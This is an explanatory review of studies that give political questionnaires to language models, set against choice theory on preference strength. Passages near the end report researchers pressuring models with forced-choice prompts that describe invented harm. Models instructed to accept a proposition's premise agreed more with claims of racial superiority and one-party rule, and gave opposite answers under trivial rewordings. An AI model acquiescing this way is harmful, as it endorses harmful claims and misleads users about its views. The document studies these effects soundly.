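# Forced-choice political questionnaires and graded measures of what language models prefer

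## How political questionnaires are given to language models

A large language model is a computer program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. Companies train such models further to hold conversations, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. People ask these chatbots about politics, and researchers want to know whether the answers favour one side. To find out, they usually use a questionnaire written for people. The researcher shows the model each political statement with a list of permitted answers, records which answer it picks, and scores the answers using the questionnaire's rule. The result is a position on a political map or a percentage of agreement with a party.

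Critics object that a forced choice shows which side a model picks but little about how strongly or reliably it favours that side. They add that forcing a model to choose may produce a position it would not otherwise take. Some researchers therefore prefer graded measures, which record the strength of a preference as well as its direction but have difficulties of their own. Both the objection and the alternative depend on how a model produces an answer and how a questionnaire converts that answer into a score.

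### From probabilities to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If a model asked for its view of a statement has a 0.6 probability of beginning its reply with "Agree" and a 0.4 probability of beginning with "Disagree", a researcher who asks ten times will usually get both answers.

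A setting called temperature controls the draw. If $z_i$ is the number the model computes for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures increase the most likely token's lead, so the 60:40 split becomes roughly 69:31 at 0.5 and 98:2 at 0.1. The formula doesn't work at zero, so by convention the software always picks the most likely token. This makes answers repeatable, but a model split 51 to 49 then gives the same answer as one split 99 to 1.

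Studies of political leaning use different temperatures. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, chose zero so that each prompt had one fixed answer. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, chose 0.7 wherever the provider allowed a choice, and averaged ten runs of each test. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024), in *GermanPartiesQA*, chose 1 because ordinary users probably encounter that setting, and saw no clear difference when they tried zero. Overall scores may therefore not depend much on the temperature. Drawing each answer only once is more worrying, because a single draw at a temperature above zero can give the less probable answer, and readers of the paper cannot tell when this has happened. Röttger and colleagues reviewed twelve papers that had given the same popular quiz to language models, and found that eight reported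 no settings. Six of those eight had very probably drawn each answer once at a temperature above zero.

### The Political Compass Test

The quiz in those twelve papers was the Political Compass Test, a free website that the journalist Wayne Brittenden launched in December 2000. It has 62 one-sentence propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Seven concern the respondent's country and the world, 14 the economy, 18 personal social values, 12 wider society, five religion and six sex. For each, the respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

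A weighted sum turns the 62 answers into two scores, each between −10 and 10. The economic score runs from left to right and the social score from libertarian to authoritarian, so each respondent can be plotted as a point in one of four quadrants. The website also places well-known politicians on the same map, so readers can compare a respondent's position with theirs.

Röttger and colleagues' prompt opens with a question about the model's opinion, then gives the proposition (for instance, that the rich are too highly taxed) and four numbered options. It may end with an instruction to choose one of them. Rozado put a randomly chosen neutral phrase before and after each item so that no single phrasing could bias the whole result, and started a new chat for each item so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

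Chatbots often reply in sentences, which must then be matched to one of the test's options. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to do this, and its choices agreed with Rozado's own on 93% of a sample of 119 replies. The average conversational model in the study gave a reply that fit no option 11% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 33% of the time, mostly by stating that it had no political preferences. Rozado then asked again, up to ten times. If no reply was usable, Rozado left the item blank, or filled in a random answer in the three tests that cannot be scored with gaps. Random answers were rare (105 out of 96,240). The retries probably matter more, because a model that declines nine times and picks "agree" on the tenth is scored the same as a model that picks "agree" at once.

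### Voting advice quizzes, from prompt to score

Voting advice applications are quizzes that show voters which parties they agree with most. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education issues before major elections, had been used more than 130 million times by August 2023, according to the TUM School of Management (2023). Each edition contains 38 policy statements. The parties supply official answers, and users choose "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". Users then see their percentage match with each party rather than a position on a map.

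The scoring rule is short. Code "disagree" as 0, "neutral" as ½ and "agree" as 1. If $a_s$ is the party's answer to statement $s$, $b_s$ the user's, and $N$ the number of statements, then

$$\text{match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\left(1 - |a_s - b_s|\right)$$

Identical answers earn a full point, opposite answers earn nothing, and a neutral answer set against a definite one earns half a point.

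In one of the first studies of ChatGPT, *The political ideology of conversational AI*, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) gave it the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2021 federal election. One statement was that air traffic should be taxed more heavily. The prompt restricted ChatGPT to the quiz's three answers, though its replies to such prompts still averaged 81 words. ChatGPT agreed with the statement. The Greens also agree, so they get one point, while the far-right AfD disagrees and gets none. A neutral reply would have given each party half a point. Over all 38 statements, ChatGPT's answers matched the Greens' on 21, earned half a point on 13 and contradicted them on four, for a total of 27.5 points out of 38, or 72.4%. For the AfD, the counts were 8, 13 and 17, or 38.2%.

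The published answers also show how the neutral option affected the scores. ChatGPT answered neutral on 13 statements, which earned seven points with the Greens and seven with the AfD. The entire gap between the two parties therefore comes from the other 25 statements, where the Greens collected 20.5 points and the AfD 7.5. Without a neutral option, ChatGPT would have had to agree or disagree with each of the 13, and these data don't show which it would have chosen.

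Hartmann and colleagues also repeated the same prompts in the same order. The match with the Greens dropped to 65.8%, though they still came first, and the match with the AfD rose to 44.7%. Since the prompts were identical, random sampling is the most likely cause. This shift of six or seven points is a useful reference when judging small differences between models.

Researchers need a rule for refusals here too. Batzner and colleagues recorded both balanced answers and refusals as "neutral", so a reply saying that a language model has no opinions received half a point with every party that had taken a side. Rozado instead asked the question again after such a reply.

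### Three meanings of "forced choice"

Writers on this subject use "forced choice" for three separate features of a questionnaire, and much confusion follows when they run together.

The term "forced choice" can refer to three features. The first is a fixed list of options from which every answer must come. Questionnaires with this feature are called fixed-choice questionnaires, and both the Wahl-O-Mat and the Political Compass Test qualify. The second is a requirement to take a side, with no neutral option and no right to decline. This is the strict meaning of "forced choice", and it applies to the Political Compass Test but not to the Wahl-O-Mat. The third is the forced-choice prompt, a sentence that a researcher adds to tell the model that it must pick an option. Neither quiz contains such a sentence. Researchers began adding it because chatbots so often failed to pick. Röttger and colleagues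 found prompts of this kind in ten of the twelve papers they reviewed, and their experiments showed that models answer differently without them.

These features do not always occur together. Batzner and colleagues told their models that every prompt must be answered but included "neutral" among the answers, so a model could obey without taking a side. Feng, Park and colleagues used the opposite arrangement in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They gave text-generating models a proposition from the Political Compass Test and asked for a response, without listing answers or telling the models to choose one. A second program then classified the text as agreeing or disagreeing. The model could write anything, but the test has no category for a response that neither agrees nor disagrees.

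Survey researchers used forced choice on people long before it was used on language models. Pew Research Center's *Why the typology quiz questions are asked the way they are* (2014) answers complaints about a quiz that made respondents choose which statement in each of 23 opposed pairs came closer to their view. Americans split 44% to 47% on a pair about poverty, and Pew accepted that many of them probably saw something in both statements. Pew defended the format on the grounds that the pairs reveal how a person's values fit together across topics, and said explicitly that it did not aim to measure how strongly people hold those values.

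The Political Compass Test records some information about strength of opinion, with two grades of agreement and two of disagreement that enter the weighted sum. Researchers lose information about strength when they merge "agree" with "strongly agree", replace the original options with yes and no or with a choice between A and B, or put free text through a classifier with coarse categories. For example, when Röttger and colleagues compared the quiz with open-ended answers, they sorted the open-ended answers into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", so mild and strong agreement counted the same.

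Even where the four grades are kept, they do not necessarily mean the same thing for every model. ChatGPT answers by choosing a phrase such as "strongly agree". Some of the older models that Feng and colleagues tested, such as Google's BERT, can only fill in blanks. The researchers had these models complete the sentence "I … with this statement" and took each model's ten most likely words. They added up the probabilities of words like "agree" and "support", did the same for words like "disagree" and "oppose", and recorded strong agreement if the first total exceeded the second by more than 0.3. "Strongly" here refers to a difference in probability, so two models can appear next to each other on the map even though their scores measure different things.

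### The first studies and the appeal of a single score

People began giving ChatGPT political questionnaires within days of its release on 30 November 2022. UnHerd (2022) reported on 7 December that David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, had entered several online political tests into the chatbot and published the results on 5 December. The fuller version, Rozado (2023), covered 15 tests, 14 of which placed ChatGPT's answers left of centre. Rozado often added a request to choose one of the listed answers. When asked directly about its politics, ChatGPT often described itself as neutral, and the contrast with its test results drew much of the attention.

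Hartmann and colleagues followed in January 2023 with three preregistered experiments. They counted 630 political statements, including repeats of 130 distinct ones: 38 from the Wahl-O-Mat, 30 from its Dutch counterpart StemWijzer and 62 from the Political Compass Test. They gave ChatGPT each German and compass statement six times, once in the main run and once in each of five checks, which repeated, reordered, rephrased, negated or translated the prompts. The Greens came first or tied for first in every German run, and the Dutch green party GroenLinks came first in the Netherlands. ChatGPT landed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the compass in every run.

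The paper's best-known conclusion was that ChatGPT would most likely have voted Green. Hartmann and colleagues reached it by dividing each party's match by the sum of the matches of all six parties, which gives the Greens about 20.5%, the Left party 19% and the AfD 11%. The order is fairly stable, but the phrase "would have voted for" doesn't convey how slim the Greens' lead is.

Feng and colleagues tested 14 models in May 2023 and found them in all four quadrants, with BERT and its relatives more socially conservative than the GPT models. They used the score to trace where political leanings come from. After they further trained RoBERTa on text from left-leaning Reddit forums, its social score moved from 2.97 to −3.03. Such a comparison needs a score that means the same thing before and after training, and a standard quiz seems to provide one.

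The quizzes also appealed to researchers for practical reasons. They were online, easy to automate and already familiar to journalists. The Wahl-O-Mat came with official party positions, so researchers could compare a model with the parties and the electorate without deciding for themselves what counts as left. By early 2024 Rozado had given 11 tests to 24 conversational models ten times each, or 2,640 runs in all. The models' average position on the compass was −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one. Batzner and colleagues assembled 418 statements from 11 German elections and found a left-green tendency in all six commercial models they tested, though a weaker one than Hartmann and colleagues had reported.

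Researchers still work this way. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave seven freely available models the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2025 German election and concluded that larger models were further left. DeepSeek R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could not limit it to one word and had every model put its final "yes", "neutral" or "no" between markers. Simplescaling S1 gave 21 neutral answers to the German statements and none to the same statements in English, which suggests that a neutral answer can depend on the language of the question as much as on its content. For the same election, Anna Kruspe and Buket Kurtulus, whose study SCE summarised, asked ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek to answer each statement 100 times in German and English to rule out random fluctuation. Such repetition also measures how often a model agrees with each statement,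 which can distinguish a model that nearly always agrees from one that agrees slightly more often than it disagrees.

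## What an agree-or-disagree answer leaves out

Discussions of political questionnaires often confuse three things: how often a model agrees with a statement, how strongly it prefers one side, and whether it has a preference at all. Asking the model the same question 100 times measures only the first. Suppose, for example, that a questionnaire contains the statement "The government should help low-paid workers by raising the minimum wage rather than by giving them a tax credit."

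Direction is which policy the answer favours, the minimum wage if the respondent agrees and the tax credit if they disagree. Preference strength is how much more the respondent values one policy than the other. Choice probability is how often the respondent would agree if asked the same question many times. Indifference means valuing the two policies equally. Indeterminacy means having no settled ranking of them, or a ranking that depends on details the statement leaves out, such as the size of the wage rise. Consistency across wordings means favouring the same policy when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, such as when the two policies swap places in the sentence.

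The table describes six imaginary respondents, who could be people or models.

| Respondent | Preference | Agrees with the statement | Agrees after the policies swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Minimum wage, by a wide margin | 95% | 5% |
| Mild | Minimum wage, by a narrow margin | 95% | 5% |
| Torn | Minimum wage, by a wide margin, but finds the comparison hard | 60% | 40% |
| Indifferent | Values both equally | 50% | 50% |
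| Unsettled | Has no ranking | 50% | 50% |
| Agreeable | Unknown; agrees with almost any statement | 95% | 95% |

The committed and mild respondents differ only in strength; even a mild preference favours one policy, unlike indifference. The torn respondent matches the committed one in direction and strength but has a much lower choice probability. The agreeable respondent is as likely as the committed one to agree with the original statement but favours the tax credit when the policies swap places, so its first answer doesn't indicate a direction. The indifferent and unsettled respondents split evenly under both wordings, so consistency isn't a sign of a settled opinion.

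Indifferent and unsettled respondents look identical in the table, but a small bonus can distinguish them. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells an example from the statistician L. J. Savage in which a child hesitates between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell. The child immediately picks it over the plain bicycle but still hesitates between it and the pony. If the child had valued the plain bicycle and the pony exactly equally, the bell should have been enough to make the child choose the new bicycle over the pony. In the political case, the bonus might be a simpler application form for the tax credit. An indifferent respondent should then choose the tax credit about as reliably as it would choose the simpler form over the longer one, while an unsettled respondent would still split almost evenly.

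### The argument against binary scores

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, put the usual criticism briefly: forced binary prompting "collapses preference strength, indifference, and uncertainty into a single outcome". The full argument has four steps:

1. Language models have graded dispositions, meaning that they tend towards one answer or the other to a greater or lesser degree.
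2. A binary answer turns many different dispositions into the same output.
3. The differences that disappear matter, either for what models do or for how they compare with one another.
4. Binary scores can therefore mislead.

The probability a model assigns to each possible answer may have nothing to do with the content of the question, so it is not enough to establish a graded disposition. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) calculates the score of a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", on the Political Compass Test. Such a model scores about 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks like a clear authoritarian leaning. The social axis has more than twice as many weighted items as the economic one, so the effect of always picking the first option accumulates there. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the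 smallest model they tested scored exactly where a model that ignored the questions would.

A graded tendency to give an answer is not necessarily a graded preference between policies. This problem affects binary scores at least as much, because every binary answer comes from the same probabilities. Researchers can test whether the answers depend on the content by reordering the options and rewording the items. The claim about graded dispositions holds for the models and items that pass these tests.

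In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) also questions whether the disposition that a forced choice brings out is the one that matters. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would", to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The version trained only to predict text often continued in a partisan voice, sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing, while the chat version gave balanced overviews. Tam argues that an agree-or-disagree test doesn't allow a balanced answer, so it cannot distinguish a liberal bias from default answers that happen to count as liberal.

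Tam also measured a partisan signal inside the model, using a direction in its internal activity that separates tweets by Democratic and Republican members of Congress. Across the 84 prompts, the signal ranged over 1.75 units in the first version and 0.40 in the chat version. In the chat version it stayed almost entirely on the Republican side, even though the text was neutral. A model can therefore have a graded internal signal that doesn't appear in its writing, so critics of binary scores need to say whether they mean a disposition in the model's internal activity or in what it writes. The evidence comes from one small model, and Tam warns against reading the first version's scores as left or right, because the direction came from the chat version.

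A binary answer loses information because it can be the same whether a model favors it narrowly or by a wide margin. Several binary answers together can reveal degree without ratings if the items run from mild to extreme. For example, if three items propose minimum wages of $12, $15 and $20, the point at which a respondent stops agreeing shows how far that respondent would go. But the Political Compass Test spreads its propositions over many topics, so adding up the answers mostly counts the issues on which a model falls on one side. Even items ordered from mild to extreme measure how far a respondent would go, not how firmly the respondent holds the view.

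Whether the lost differences matter is harder to settle. Users see a chatbot's reply and not its probability, but the probability affects how many of them get each answer. At a temperature of 1, a model with a 0.55 probability of agreeing disagrees for 45 users in 100, and a model with a 0.95 probability disagrees for five. The weaker leaning is also easier to reverse. The log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities) are 0.20 for the first model and 2.94 for the second. A rewording that lowers both by 0.5 reduces the first model's probability of agreeing to 0.43, which reverses its direction, and the second's only to 0.92.

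There is less evidence on behaviour. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice questionnaire, and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of the National Council. The models leaned left. On actual Swiss referenda, however, they agreed most with two centrist parties, Die Mitte and the FDP, rather than with the Social Democrats and the Greens. The questionnaire therefore predicted the votes poorly, but not necessarily because it lacked information about the strength of the models' preferences. Two of the models voted no on 83 to 94% of the concrete proposals in the referenda, and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which suggests a habit of rejecting change. A graded version of the same questionnaire might have predicted the votes no better.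 Mahajan and colleagues offer more direct evidence that information about strength matters. When models could decline to rank two values, rankings from the remaining comparisons matched their forced choices in concrete dilemmas more closely.

### Two models and ten items

An invented example shows how a binary score can mislead. Model A gives the left-wing answer with probability 0.55 on each of ten items. Model B gives it with probability 0.95 on seven items and 0.05 on the other three. A researcher who records the likelier answer each time scores A at 10 out of 10 and B at 7 out of 10, so A looks further left. The mean probabilities put them the other way round:

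$$\bar p_A = 0.55, \qquad \bar p_B = \frac{7 \times 0.95 + 3 \times 0.05}{10} = 0.68$$

Changing the temperature setting alone can reverse which of models A and B comes out further left. At zero, A always gives 10 left-wing answers and B gives 7. If the researcher instead draws each answer once at a temperature of 1, A averages 5.5 left-wing answers and B averages 6.8. B then comes out further left in about 68% of runs and A in about 15%, with ties in the rest. Many papers have omitted their settings, so readers cannot tell which of these comparisons they are looking at.

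The numbers are somewhat contrived, because the ranking reverses only if A's probability lies between 0.5 and 0.68. At 0.7, both methods would put A further left. But the reversal would still occur if B had six left-leaning items instead of seven, since its mean would be 0.59, still above A's. The example proves that a reversal is possible, but only data from real models can show how often it happens.

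Neither score is wrong, because A leans left on more issues, while B would give left-wing answers to more users. The mean also hides how a model's answers vary between items. A model with a probability of 0.68 on every item would get the same mean as B, which is firmly right-wing on three items. To avoid both problems, researchers have to publish the probability for each item.

### Does a stronger preference make a choice more certain?

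Calling B's leanings stronger than A's requires a further assumption, that the probability of choosing an option rises with the strength of the preference for it. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, treat this as a premise and work out what follows from it. If $S(i,j)$ is the strength of the preference for option $i$ over option $j$, and $P(i,j)$ the probability of choosing $i$, the premise is that for any two pairs

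$$S(i,j) > S(k,l) \iff P(i,j) > P(k,l)$$

In the best-known version, strength is the difference between the values $u$ of the two options:

$$P(i,j) = F\big(u(i) - u(j)\big)$$

Here $F$ is an increasing function with $F(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so equal values produce an even split. If $F$ is the logistic curve, the difference in value equals the log-odds, which makes log-odds a natural measure of how strong a preference is. Many random utility models, which add random variation to each option's value, lead to this formula.

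Experiments have long supported the assumption. Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have found that people more reliably pick the brighter of two lights, or the louder of two sounds, when the difference is larger. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes similar results for preferences. In a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, people did not always choose the gamble with the higher estimated value, but they chose it more often as the gap in value widened.

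A respondent can choose an option consistently without valuing it much more than the alternative. In Savage's example, a child offered a bicycle or the same bicycle with a bell picks the one with the bell every time, although a bell is worth very little. Similarly, a political questionnaire could ask whether a respondent prefers a $15 minimum wage or the same wage with a free leaflet explaining it. A model might choose the leaflet with probability 0.99 and still treat it as almost worthless. When one option is at least as good in every respect and better in some, even a tiny advantage can make the choice certain. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) supports this with experiments testing whether people choose such an option at least as consistently as they choose in any other comparison. The experiments could not reject this rule for choices between options with several features or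 between payments at different times, but 10% of the relevant lottery problems showed a significant violation.

The difficulty of a comparison can also change the probability while the gap in value stays the same. He and Natenzon report an experiment in which prison inmates in Michigan had to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. People picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape and 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. The model that He and Natenzon study allows for this by dividing the difference in value by a distance $d$ between the options:

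$$P(i,j) = F\left(\frac{u(i) - u(j)}{d(i,j)}\right)$$

The more two options differ in kind, the closer the probability of choosing one over the other is to one half. Political questions often compare very different options, such as lower taxes and cleaner air, so a probability of 0.6 may reflect a weak preference or a hard comparison. He and Natenzon prove that this model fits a set of choices if and only if the choices pass one test. For example, if someone chooses $i$ over $j$ 60% of the time and $j$ over $k$ 80% of the time, they must choose $i$ over $k$ more than 60% of the time. The simpler model, which leaves out the difference $d$ between options, requires at least 80%, and real choices often break that stricter rule.

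The constant-error model is the extreme case, in which a respondent chooses the better option with probability $1 - e$ however large the gap. If $e$ is 0.05, trivial and enormous preferences both give a probability of 0.95, which shows only which option is preferred. A chatbot whose training rewarded decisive answers could behave like this. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter note that the premise holds even here if strength can take only three values: for, against and neither. Similarly, He and Natenzon define strength as the difference divided by the distance. The premise holds under such definitions, but strength no longer has its ordinary meaning of how much the outcome matters to the chooser.

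Assumptions about $F$ can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter describe two buyers, one who likes risk and one who avoids it, whose preferences among three gambles have the same order of strength, so a researcher cannot use the order of their choice probabilities to tell them apart. A researcher who assumes a particular shape for $F$ would still get a precise estimate of a buyer's attitude to risk, because the assumption supplies the missing information.

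Choices can mislead even about the direction of a preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that choosing an option more than half the time does not show that the chooser values it more, unless one assumes something about the random variation. Suppose a voter values the minimum wage one point above the tax credit six times in ten, and four points below it the other four times. The voter chooses the minimum wage 60% of the time, yet on average values the tax credit one point more. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues address this by measuring how long each choice takes, because people usually decide faster when the difference is large. Quick choices of the tax credit would reveal the less frequent but stronger preference. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) applies response times to large surveys to rank groups by strength of preference. The method does not carry over easily to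 language models, because a model that answers in a single token does the same amount of calculation whether the choice is easy or hard.

Pooling answers creates a further ambiguity. Si (2026) points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that if 60% of all choices favour an option, everyone may be choosing it 60% of the time, or 60% of people may always choose it. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. For a single chooser whose probabilities depend only on value, the last figure should exceed 84%. The 61% makes sense if about half the people always prefer chocolate, with most of them preferring KitKat to M&M's, and everyone else prefers fruit snacks. Researchers who average a model's answers over ten wordings face the same ambiguity. A 60% agreement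 rate can mean a weak leaning, with a 0.6 probability of agreement under every wording, or inconsistency across wordings, with certain agreement under six and certain disagreement under four.

Some methods for training models already infer how strongly people prefer a reply from how predictable their choices are. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) do this in *MixDPO*, observing that two people may prefer the same reply with different strength. Their method improved the result of training by 11.2 points on one small model. This suggests that predictability is useful information about the people who compare replies, but a person can choose predictably even when the choice hardly matters to them.

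### Asking people how much they care

Survey researchers can check a measure of preference strength without relying on choice probabilities, by seeing what people will pay or do for their opinions. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) define a preference as a number between −1 and 1. Its sign is the direction, and its size, which they call intensity, determines how likely a person is to take action that requires money or effort. They asked 3,551 Americans about ten policies and randomly assigned each person to one of three questionnaires. One used a Likert scale from strong opposition to strong support. Another added a question about how important the issue was to the respondent. The third used quadratic voting, in which each person has 100 credits to buy votes for or against the policies. One vote on a policy costs one credit, two cost four and three cost nine, so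 buying many votes on one policy leaves fewer credits for the others.

Respondents could then donate part of a possible $100 lottery prize to groups on either side of the gun control and immigration debates. Four months later, some of them could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. People who chose the ends of the Likert scale donated more than people with milder answers, so ordinary ratings contain information about how strongly people hold their views. Quadratic votes predicted donations better than the ratings did. In the later tasks, they were at least twice as strongly related to behaviour as the ratings were, though the smaller samples made those estimates less certain. Adding the importance question to the Likert scale did not improve its predictions by a statistically clear amount.

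Quadratic voting helped most to tell respondents apart where nearly all of them gave the same answer. On the Likert scale, most respondents strongly supported equal pay for women and men. When they had to use credits to vote, the proportion of women was steadily higher among those who cast more votes for equal pay. Two respondents who both answer "strongly agree" may therefore differ greatly in how much they care about the issue, and the same could be true of two models with identical questionnaire scores.

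Cavaillé and colleagues describe quadratic voting as a forced-choice method, but it forces people to choose between issues and lets them cast no votes on an issue they don't care about. It is also more demanding for respondents. In their study, the quadratic voting group lost 10% of its data, compared with 4% in the other two groups, partly because more people dropped out. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and Slavin, 2017) found no such difference. As with all personal scales, three votes from a budget may also mean different things to different people.

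Cavaillé and colleagues warn against asking too much of respondents, citing 1991 work by the psychologist Jon Krosnick. Krosnick argued that people who find a survey question hard, or have little interest in it, often satisfice, meaning they settle for an acceptable answer instead of working out their own. They may take the first reasonable option, agree with any statement they are given, or endorse the status quo. A language model that always picks the first option, or that rejects nearly every referendum, produces a similar pattern of answers. The cause must be different, since models don't get bored or tired, but in both cases a researcher would be wrong to read the answer as a political view.

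### Answers with no attitude behind them

Some people who agree or disagree with a statement may have no view on it. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people chose the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin. Converse estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have chosen the same side both times.

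Answers from the first of three interviews predicted those from the third as well as answers from the second did. This did not look like people gradually changing their minds. Converse proposed that some people had fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random. This "black and white" model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, which asked whether government or private business should provide housing and electrical power. If a share $s$ of people never change sides and the rest are equally likely to choose either side each time, the proportion on the same side twice is $s + (1-s)/2$. A proportion of 0.65 on a typical question gives $s = 0.3$, so seven people in ten would have had no real opinion on it. Converse concluded that researchers should not try to place everyone on every issue.

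*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 article in the *American Political Science Review*, rejected the idea that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, and argued that a real attitude can produce different answers at different times. The dispute was hard to settle because both views can predict the same pattern of answers. If everyone had a mild leaning and chose their usual side 77% of the time, 13 in 20 would be on the same side twice and 47.5% would be on the same side three times, the same proportions as under Converse's model.

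Asking a language model the same question 100 times in separate chats easily shows whether it picks a side about 50 times, 77 times or every time. However, stable answers, which Converse took as a sign of real opinion, are much weaker evidence of it in a model. A model that always picks the first option would give perfectly stable answers, and only changing the order of the options or the wording of the question would reveal this.

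## The Political Compass Test with and without a forced answer

In early 2024, when most published Political Compass scores for language models came from a single prompt, Röttger and colleagues tested how changing the prompt affects the answers. Ten of the twelve earlier papers they reviewed had used a forced-choice prompt. Some authors considered this technically necessary because the quiz accepts only its four options, while one team thought forcing a choice left the model free to show its biases.

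Only three of the twelve papers had tried other wordings or orders. ChatGPT looked much more centrist when Hartmann and colleagues negated the propositions. Another team shuffled the propositions 100 times and got substantially different scores from run to run. All twelve papers tested some version of GPT-3.5, and seven tested no other model.

### Ten models and no instruction to choose

Röttger and colleagues gave all 62 propositions to ten models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, the related model Zephyr, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompt listed the four options but didn't tell the model to pick one. A program counted a reply as valid if it named exactly one option.

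The two Mistral models gave valid answers to 47 and 44 propositions, and the Llama models to between 4 and 28. One version of GPT-3.5 gave a single valid answer, and the other gave none, as did Zephyr and both versions of GPT-4. Nearly all the published scores are for GPT models, which therefore could not be scored unless a researcher forced them to answer.

Two of the researchers read 100 invalid replies, ten from each model, to see what the models had written instead. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not hold opinions, but it declined to answer in only six. It argued for both sides in 63 and for one side in 22. None of these replies fits the test's answer options, although the 22 one-sided ones show the kind of leaning the test is supposed to detect.

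The researchers then added four forced-choice prompts of increasing severity. Two told the model to pick an option or to reply with nothing else, and two also described invented harm that would follow if it didn't. Mistral's older version always complied, and GPT-3.5 gave at least 80.6% valid answers. GPT-4 hardly ever gave one, whatever the instruction. The Llama models obeyed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned harm. The same forced-choice prompt therefore affects models differently, and the propositions that end up with an answer differ from model to model.

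These counts show how often a model took a side, but not how often pressure changed the side it took. Rozado's repeat of the 11 tests without the closing request to choose offers a partial check. The share of unusable replies from chat models rose from 11% to 20%, but the results barely changed. Rozado also lowered the temperature, allowed longer replies and kept asking again after an unusable one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the request. Rozado's classifier could also match a reply to an option that the reply never named, so some of the one-sided arguments that Röttger and colleagues threw out might have counted as answers in Rozado's tests.

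### What a side picked under pressure can show

Röttger and colleagues argue from the invalid replies that if a model takes a side only when forced to, researchers aren't justified in drawing conclusions about the model from its answer.

The argument is convincing if the aim is to describe what ordinary users see. Few people give a chatbot four numbered options, and even fewer threaten it. If GPT-4 normally sets out both sides of a question about taxes, few users would see the "agree" it gives when forced to choose.

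It is less convincing as a claim about what the model is disposed to do. Some properties show only under pressure, just as a spring's stiffness shows only when someone pulls on it. The disclaimers are also weak evidence that a model has no leaning, because a company can train a chatbot to say that it has no opinions whether or not its other answers favour one side.

Pressure can also produce an answer that has little to do with politics. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families under hundreds of prompts, some of which told the model to accept each proposition's premise. In conversations where the model first wrote out an answer, this instruction moved the social score in the authoritarian direction for all 12 model variants, by between 0.59 and 3.12 points. On a scale from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree",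 agreement rose on average by 1.32 for a proposition about racial superiority, 1.22 for one about the advantages of a one-party state, and 1.20 for one saying that astrology explains many things. These were the largest changes, and the paper picked them out afterwards. But astrology is not a political topic, so the instruction seems to have made the models more willing to agree with whatever they read.

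We can still learn something from a forced answer about how the model responds to the proposition, even if the model would rather not have given it, provided it picks the same side when the researcher changes the instruction, the wording and the order of the options. If the answer changes with the instruction, it mostly reflects how the model responds to instructions.

### New wordings and free text

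Röttger and colleagues tested wording on the two models that complied most, the older Mistral 7B and the newer GPT-3.5. They kept the forced-choice prompt and changed only the opening question, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Ten such versions moved both models by about three points on a map 20 points wide. Mistral went from −3.6 to −6.0 on the economic axis and from −5.2 to −3.5 on the social axis. GPT-3.5 went from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social axis.

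These distances exceed the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's map for 2020, but the website evidently places the two politicians close together. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings.

The models' answers to individual propositions were less stable than their overall quadrant. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14.

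In the last experiment, the models responded to each proposition in free text, such as a blog post or a contribution to a podcast. GPT-4 then classified the stance of each text, and its labels matched those of human readers almost perfectly on a sample of 200. For 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under most of the multiple-choice wordings but disagreed in most of its texts. Mistral did the same for 23.

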